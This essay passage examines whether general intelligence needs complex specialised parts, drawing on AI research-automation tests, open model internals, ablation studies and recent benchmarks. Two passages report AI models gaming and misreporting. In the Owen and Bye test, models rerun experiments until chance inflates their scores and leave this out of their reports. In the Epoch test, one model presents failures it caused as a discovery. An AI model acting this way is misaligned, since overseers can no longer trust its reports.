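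AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. It also sped up an important calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AI had made the training of AI slightly faster, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, though the size of the gain was closer to what Hanson's argument predicts. Later systems have had similar successes. *An apple picking model* describes one that made a calculation from AlphaFold run more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The expert programmers who had set the task said the system's strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

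In all these cases a computer could score each attempt quickly. Much of AI research can't be scored this way, because somebody has to decide which question to pursue and what would count as an answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on two questions from unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

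Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI that comes closer to the search for a new design. Two models had to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the published technique, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the gain from the researchers' technique, but it slowed training down, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen's full report, which has the same title, gives Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and Owen and Bye's summary treats its technique as no improvement.

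Newer models, whose training data probably included the published paper, did better but still didn't match it. The models therefore struggled to make the idea work as well as to find it. One test with one technique can't show how AI would do across all of AI research. Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

The test also showed that an automated search can require human checking, which counts of computation leave out. When they stopped making progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results, but Sol's report didn't mention the reruns and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye had to check every claim by hand, and as long as that is necessary, the speed of an automated search depends partly on how fast people can check its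 results.

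## What the AI systems built so far show

Existing language models are also evidence about how much complexity general intelligence needs. Unlike a brain, a model has separate parts whose sizes anyone can look up if its developer publishes them. Most companies don't, and even those that let people download a model's weights usually keep the training data private.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents an exception. In November 2026, the team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six language models along with their pretraining data and code. The largest has 379 billion weights. The team compared it with four other open models from about the same time, and it came first or second on most tests of programming and tool use but did worse on expert-level science.

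### The parts of one large model

| Part | Approximate size | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training algorithm | 8 kilobytes | People wrote it |
| Code for preparing data, training and testing | perhaps 34 megabytes | Engineers, partly with coding agents |
| Released pretraining data | 21.6 terabytes | The web, and text generated by other models |
| Finished weights | 758 gigabytes | Training |

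The first row is Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, which isn't part of K2-Horizon. It is 200 lines of Python that train and run a tiny language model, and Karpathy describes it as the full algorithm, with everything else "just efficiency". The model has 4,192 weights and is trained on a list of names to generate new ones. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) acknowledges that fitting the technology behind the AI boom into 200 lines may be an oversimplification, and it clearly is one where speed is concerned. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. At ten million operations a second, a generous estimate for this kind of Python, that would take about seven billion years. Like Legg's small predictor, the program shows how short the rules can be when running time is ignored.

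The second row is a guess. The team released 17 code repositories, which would total 34 megabytes if each had 50,000 lines of 40 bytes. Including the operating system and software libraries might raise the total to a few gigabytes, which is still about a hundredth of the size of the weights.

The size of the weights file is only an upper limit on the model's complexity. The file uses two bytes per weight, but developers can often store a model at about four bits per weight with little loss of ability, which would shrink this one to around 200 gigabytes. The training data is larger than the weights but contains less information than its size implies, because other models wrote or rewrote about ten trillion tokens of it. Apart from the random choices made in generating it, such text can't be more complex than the models and prompts that produced it.

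The same model would seem much more complex if its parts were counted. It has 61 layers, and 58 of them each contain 192 blocks called *experts*, plus one that is always active. In each of these layers, a small network called a router picks eight of the 192 for each token. The model therefore has 11,136 selectable experts, which hold about 97 per cent of its weights. But they all have the same structure, so one short piece of code describes every one of them, and only their weights differ.

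Making the model bigger doesn't require much more design either. Four of the six models were trained on the same 22-trillion-token corpus with nearly the same recipe. Their weights range from 10 to 75 gigabytes, yet their prediction errors fell along almost the same curve after adjusting for the final level each model reached. This is growth by repetition, as Chen and Macosko propose for the cortex.

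Some of a finished model's complexity is knowledge rather than reasoning skill. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of two models did much worse than the larger on factual questions. Its developers had expected this because more weights can retain more facts. The smaller model still beat the previous best open model on mathematical and programming problems. The minimum size for reasoning may therefore be far below that of the leading models, which also have to store many facts.

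None of these sizes includes the effort of getting the training to work. Near step 199,555 of the K2-Horizon run, the prediction error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When engineers restarted from shortly before the jump, the error mostly jumped again at nearly the same place, until they went back some 3,500 steps. They rolled the main run back 40 times in all. A list of those interventions would fit on a page, so it would add almost nothing to the model's description, even though engineers had to work to find out which ones helped.

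### Whether training produces specialised parts

The parts into which engineers divide a network don't necessarily do different jobs. In 2024, Mistral AI's researchers checked which experts their Mixtral model used for texts on different subjects and found no obvious pattern by topic. The parts premise concerns subsystems with their own functions, so K2-Horizon's 11,136 experts don't qualify just by being called experts.

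Training creates some functional parts that nobody specified. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. Its developers had trained it to predict text, and the two pathways emerged because they helped it do that.

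Other researchers look for whole systems rather than single calculations. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain scanning to find the units in 18 language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. When they *ablated* these units (switched them off), language performance fell sharply, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm. They concluded that the models have something like the human language network.

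*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives another explanation. Setting a unit to zero can put the rest of the network into a state that never occurred in training, and zeroing a few units with extreme values does the most damage, whatever their function. The method may have picked out those units. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 16 models in the same way for units that handle mathematics and units that handle other people's beliefs. Switching off the "mathematics" units often harmed reasoning about beliefs more than switching off the "belief" units did. Sometimes the units that responded least mattered more than those that responded most.

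The effect is clearer for grammar when the set of ablated units is small. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the top 0.5 per cent of grammar-related units reduced performance on a grammar test by 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. Ablating the top 5 per cent reduced it by 15.17 per cent, compared with 12.72 per cent for random units. So a small group of units seems to be important for grammar, but the group has no clear boundary, and beyond a certain size the choice of units hardly matters.

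Studies of multilingual models found a shared system with smaller additions for individual languages. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing about 1 per cent of the weights disrupted every language in nearly all of the six models tested. It also made the models much worse at predicting activity in the language areas of people's brains. Removing weights that were important for one language had weaker and more selective effects.

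### Telling a module from a label

Neuropsychologists have long used *double dissociation* to distinguish abilities. If one injury destroys reading but spares arithmetic, and another does the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) applied this test to English and Chinese in 17 models. Ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating English-selective neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The method used to measure a neuron's importance also affected which language showed the effect and how clear it was.

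Even a clean double dissociation can occur without modules. In a network of 10,000 units, each unit might contribute a random amount to French and an unrelated random amount to arithmetic. Removing the 100 units that matter most to either skill would damage that skill far more than the other, even though the network has no separate French and arithmetic parts. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 study in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced such a double dissociation in a network without separate modules.

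A real module should pass harder tests. Researchers should find roughly the same units when they use different test sentences and different measures of importance. Replacing the units' activity with typical values, instead of zero, should still remove the ability. Most of the ability should also survive when researchers disable everything outside the module. Few of the proposed modules have passed all of these tests. The addition pathways come closer than most, because when researchers changed particular steps, the answers changed as they had predicted.

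Present models probably fall between having cleanly separate specialised parts and having none. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), targeted damage isolated circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but the resulting impairments overlapped heavily. *Artificial Aphasias* also reports consistent differences between the transformer's two basic operations, attention (which moves information between words) and the feed-forward layers (which process each word separately). But the damaged models did not show the same mixture of symptoms as people with *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain injury. Evidently a system can acquire much the same language with a different internal organisation. That counts against the view that general intelligence requires the same parts humans have, though the specialisation mildly supports the idea that it needs parts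 of some kind.

### Sutton, AlphaZero and Marcus

Researchers have long disagreed about whether developers should design those parts themselves. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had worked best "by a large margin". Researchers usually assume that the available computing power will stay the same, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

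Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and gave this as the reason for not building them into AI systems. He argued that designers should supply only methods that can discover and store such complexity. He therefore accepts that a finished mind is highly complex but denies that its design must be too.

DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, with a separately trained network for each. After four hours of training at chess, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program. Stockfish judged positions by rules that people had written and tuned for years. In a later match of 1,000 games between the two, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

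The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in 2018 that AlphaZero had not learned everything from data. Its designers had built in the rules of each game, network layers suited to a board, and a *tree search*, a procedure for exploring possible sequences of moves. Marcus took this as a sign that AI needs more innate structure.

DeepMind has since removed some of that structure. MuZero, from 2019, planned ahead without being given the rules by learning to predict the consequences of moves, but it kept the tree search. In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer that chose chess moves without search and reached grandmaster strength in fast online games, but it learned from ten million games that Stockfish had annotated using search. Stockfish replaced its hand-written rules for evaluating positions with a small neural network, kept its search, and has won most of the major computer championships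 since 2020.

Marcus is right to reject the blank slate, but the structure he identified is simple. A basic tree search takes a page or two of code and works for many games. The case supports the view that some built-in parts are needed, but it doesn't suggest that they approach the complexity of a genome, let alone a brain.

Language models support Sutton's argument less clearly than people often suppose. They use a general method and enormous amounts of computation, but they learn from what people have written. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that they were the right path, because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

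### What developers still build by hand

After pretraining, K2-Horizon's development became more modular. The team used trial and error to train five separate versions of the largest model, one each for search, office work, using tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included knowing when not to answer). They then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes and kept most of each version's gains. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers trained twelve specialists and then taught a single model to reproduce what all of them could do. Both teams used the specialized models to build the final one, which doesn't contain them as separate units.

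Specialists can also be kept as separate blocks, as in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), which trains only a router to choose among them, using 5 per cent of the training examples. This lets a developer add a new specialist without retraining the others. That is a good engineering reason for modularity, but it has little bearing on whether intelligence requires it.

The messiest hand-built parts are in the data. Early versions of K2-Horizon often tried to use tools that didn't exist, because some of their training examples did the same. The team wrote a program to reject faulty examples and kept adding rules as they found new faults. One example that had passed every check showed an agent repeating a useless action 819 times, with fresh reasoning for each attempt. A compact format for describing tools also left out some field names, so the model wrote "date_of_birth" where an airline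 booking tool required "dob". Correcting the format raised accuracy on a test of tool use from 74.65 to 76.98 per cent.

These rules resemble what Byrnes calls business logic in the steering subsystem, because nobody could derive them from a general principle. Any system that acts in a complicated world may need many such rules. But they are short, and most concern the quirks of file formats rather than intelligence.

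Developers also add software to a finished model. *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes Hermes Agent, which has ordinary tools such as web search and also uses skill files, or written instructions for particular tasks. People designed the system for storing these files, but the model itself writes a new one for later use after it solves a long problem or corrects an error. A background program called Curator archives any skill unused for more than 90 days.

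Agent systems have therefore regained hand-built parts, as Marcus might have expected, while training keeps absorbing some of those parts into the weights, as Sutton would have expected. The additions are tiny next to the model when measured by description length, but look much larger when measured by the number of interacting parts, especially when many agents work together. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on 900 agents organised into 35 laboratories. The agents produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than people's work and they still needed human guidance, so a large organisation evidently doesn't make up for what its members lack.

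### What the best models can and cannot do

By December 2026, models were doing some work that very few people could do, including refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They could also operate ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

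In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard for AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and most whole jobs. He finds the model expert at many things but still well below people in important parts of many tasks. He says the weaknesses are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

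The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, but that all of the work would still have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

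The next round included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of general ability. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble recognising the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

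Longer projects are harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test based on office projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The best system, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3 per cent of the 91 tasks. A person who could prove a famous theorem would rarely be so unreliable at assembling a report from emails, so the human pattern of abilities is a poor guide to which tasks will be hard for a machine.

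### Why old abilities are hard to reproduce

Hans Moravec noticed a similar mismatch in the 1980s, now known as Moravec's paradox. Computers could play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level but couldn't see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving perception and movement, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, reasoning feels harder than walking because people aren't yet as good at it.

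If Moravec is right, the oldest abilities contain the most evolved design, so human-like complexity should be most necessary for them. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies his paradox to jobs. It scores 19,000 tasks from American occupations on four factors derived from the paradox, including how much unwritten knowledge a task requires and how much data exists about it. The index predicts that management, science and engineering are the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. Because these predictions are derived from the theory, they aren't evidence for it.

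The age of an ability doesn't explain machines' progress in vision well. Vision is about as old as skilled movement, but neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs with fairly general methods once they had millions of labelled examples. The internet has no comparable record of movement, since a photograph of a hand doesn't show how hard it is gripping. On this account, machines were slow to master movement because they lacked data, not because the ability is old.

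Companies have begun to collect that data. Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had trained a robot model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 46 years of waking life, and that more data predictably improved performance. That supports the data explanation, but the quantity also raises a problem for it, because a five-year-old can dress, draw and use a fork after only about 22,000 hours awake. Children may need less data because of innate priors, or because they have sensitive skin and choose what to try next. If so, robots lack something that more recordings might not provide, although with enough recordings they might not need it.

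### Learning on the job

A new employee gradually learns how a particular office works, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can therefore use new information only while that information is in its *context*, the text it can currently read. The largest K2-Horizon model can read about 500,000 tokens at once, and beyond that it depends on notes. This somewhat resembles the condition of Henry Molaison, who could reason well about what was in front of him but couldn't form lasting memories of it.

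Developers could keep training the weights while a model is in use, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with a new task can damage performance on an earlier one. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that this is why brains have two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new events quickly. It then replays them to the cortex, mixed with older memories, so that the cortex can learn slowly without overwriting what it knows.

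This is perhaps the most specific reason to think that present models lack a subsystem. It identifies a function, explains why a single network performs it badly, and fits what happened to Molaison. But the missing part might not be complicated. Skill files and searchable notes already do some of the work of a hippocampus, and developers already mix old data with new when they train a model further. These methods don't reliably produce the gradual improvement in judgement that comes from months of practice in one job.

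### Missing parts or too little training

The remaining gaps may exist because models lack subsystems that people have. The clearest example is the ability to learn on the job. Models may also lack a dependable way of judging quality. That seems to be why a model preferred its own work to better work by people on Epoch's research tasks, and the 900 agents didn't acquire this ability by working together. Owen and Bye found much the same weakness when models tried to invent a training method. If one missing ability causes all these failures, larger versions of the same system could keep failing in the same ways.

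The other reading is that the gaps shrink as models get larger and train on more of the relevant tasks. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher tried to get AI to do his own work, and it failed every task. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty. Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on Epoch's general index, a score that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend.

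AI agents have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, caution that high scores on such tests do not mean AI can take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Many of the skills that employers value are for handling what happens between tasks.

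The shrinking gaps seem to me too strong a phrase for some of this evidence, and too weak for the rest.
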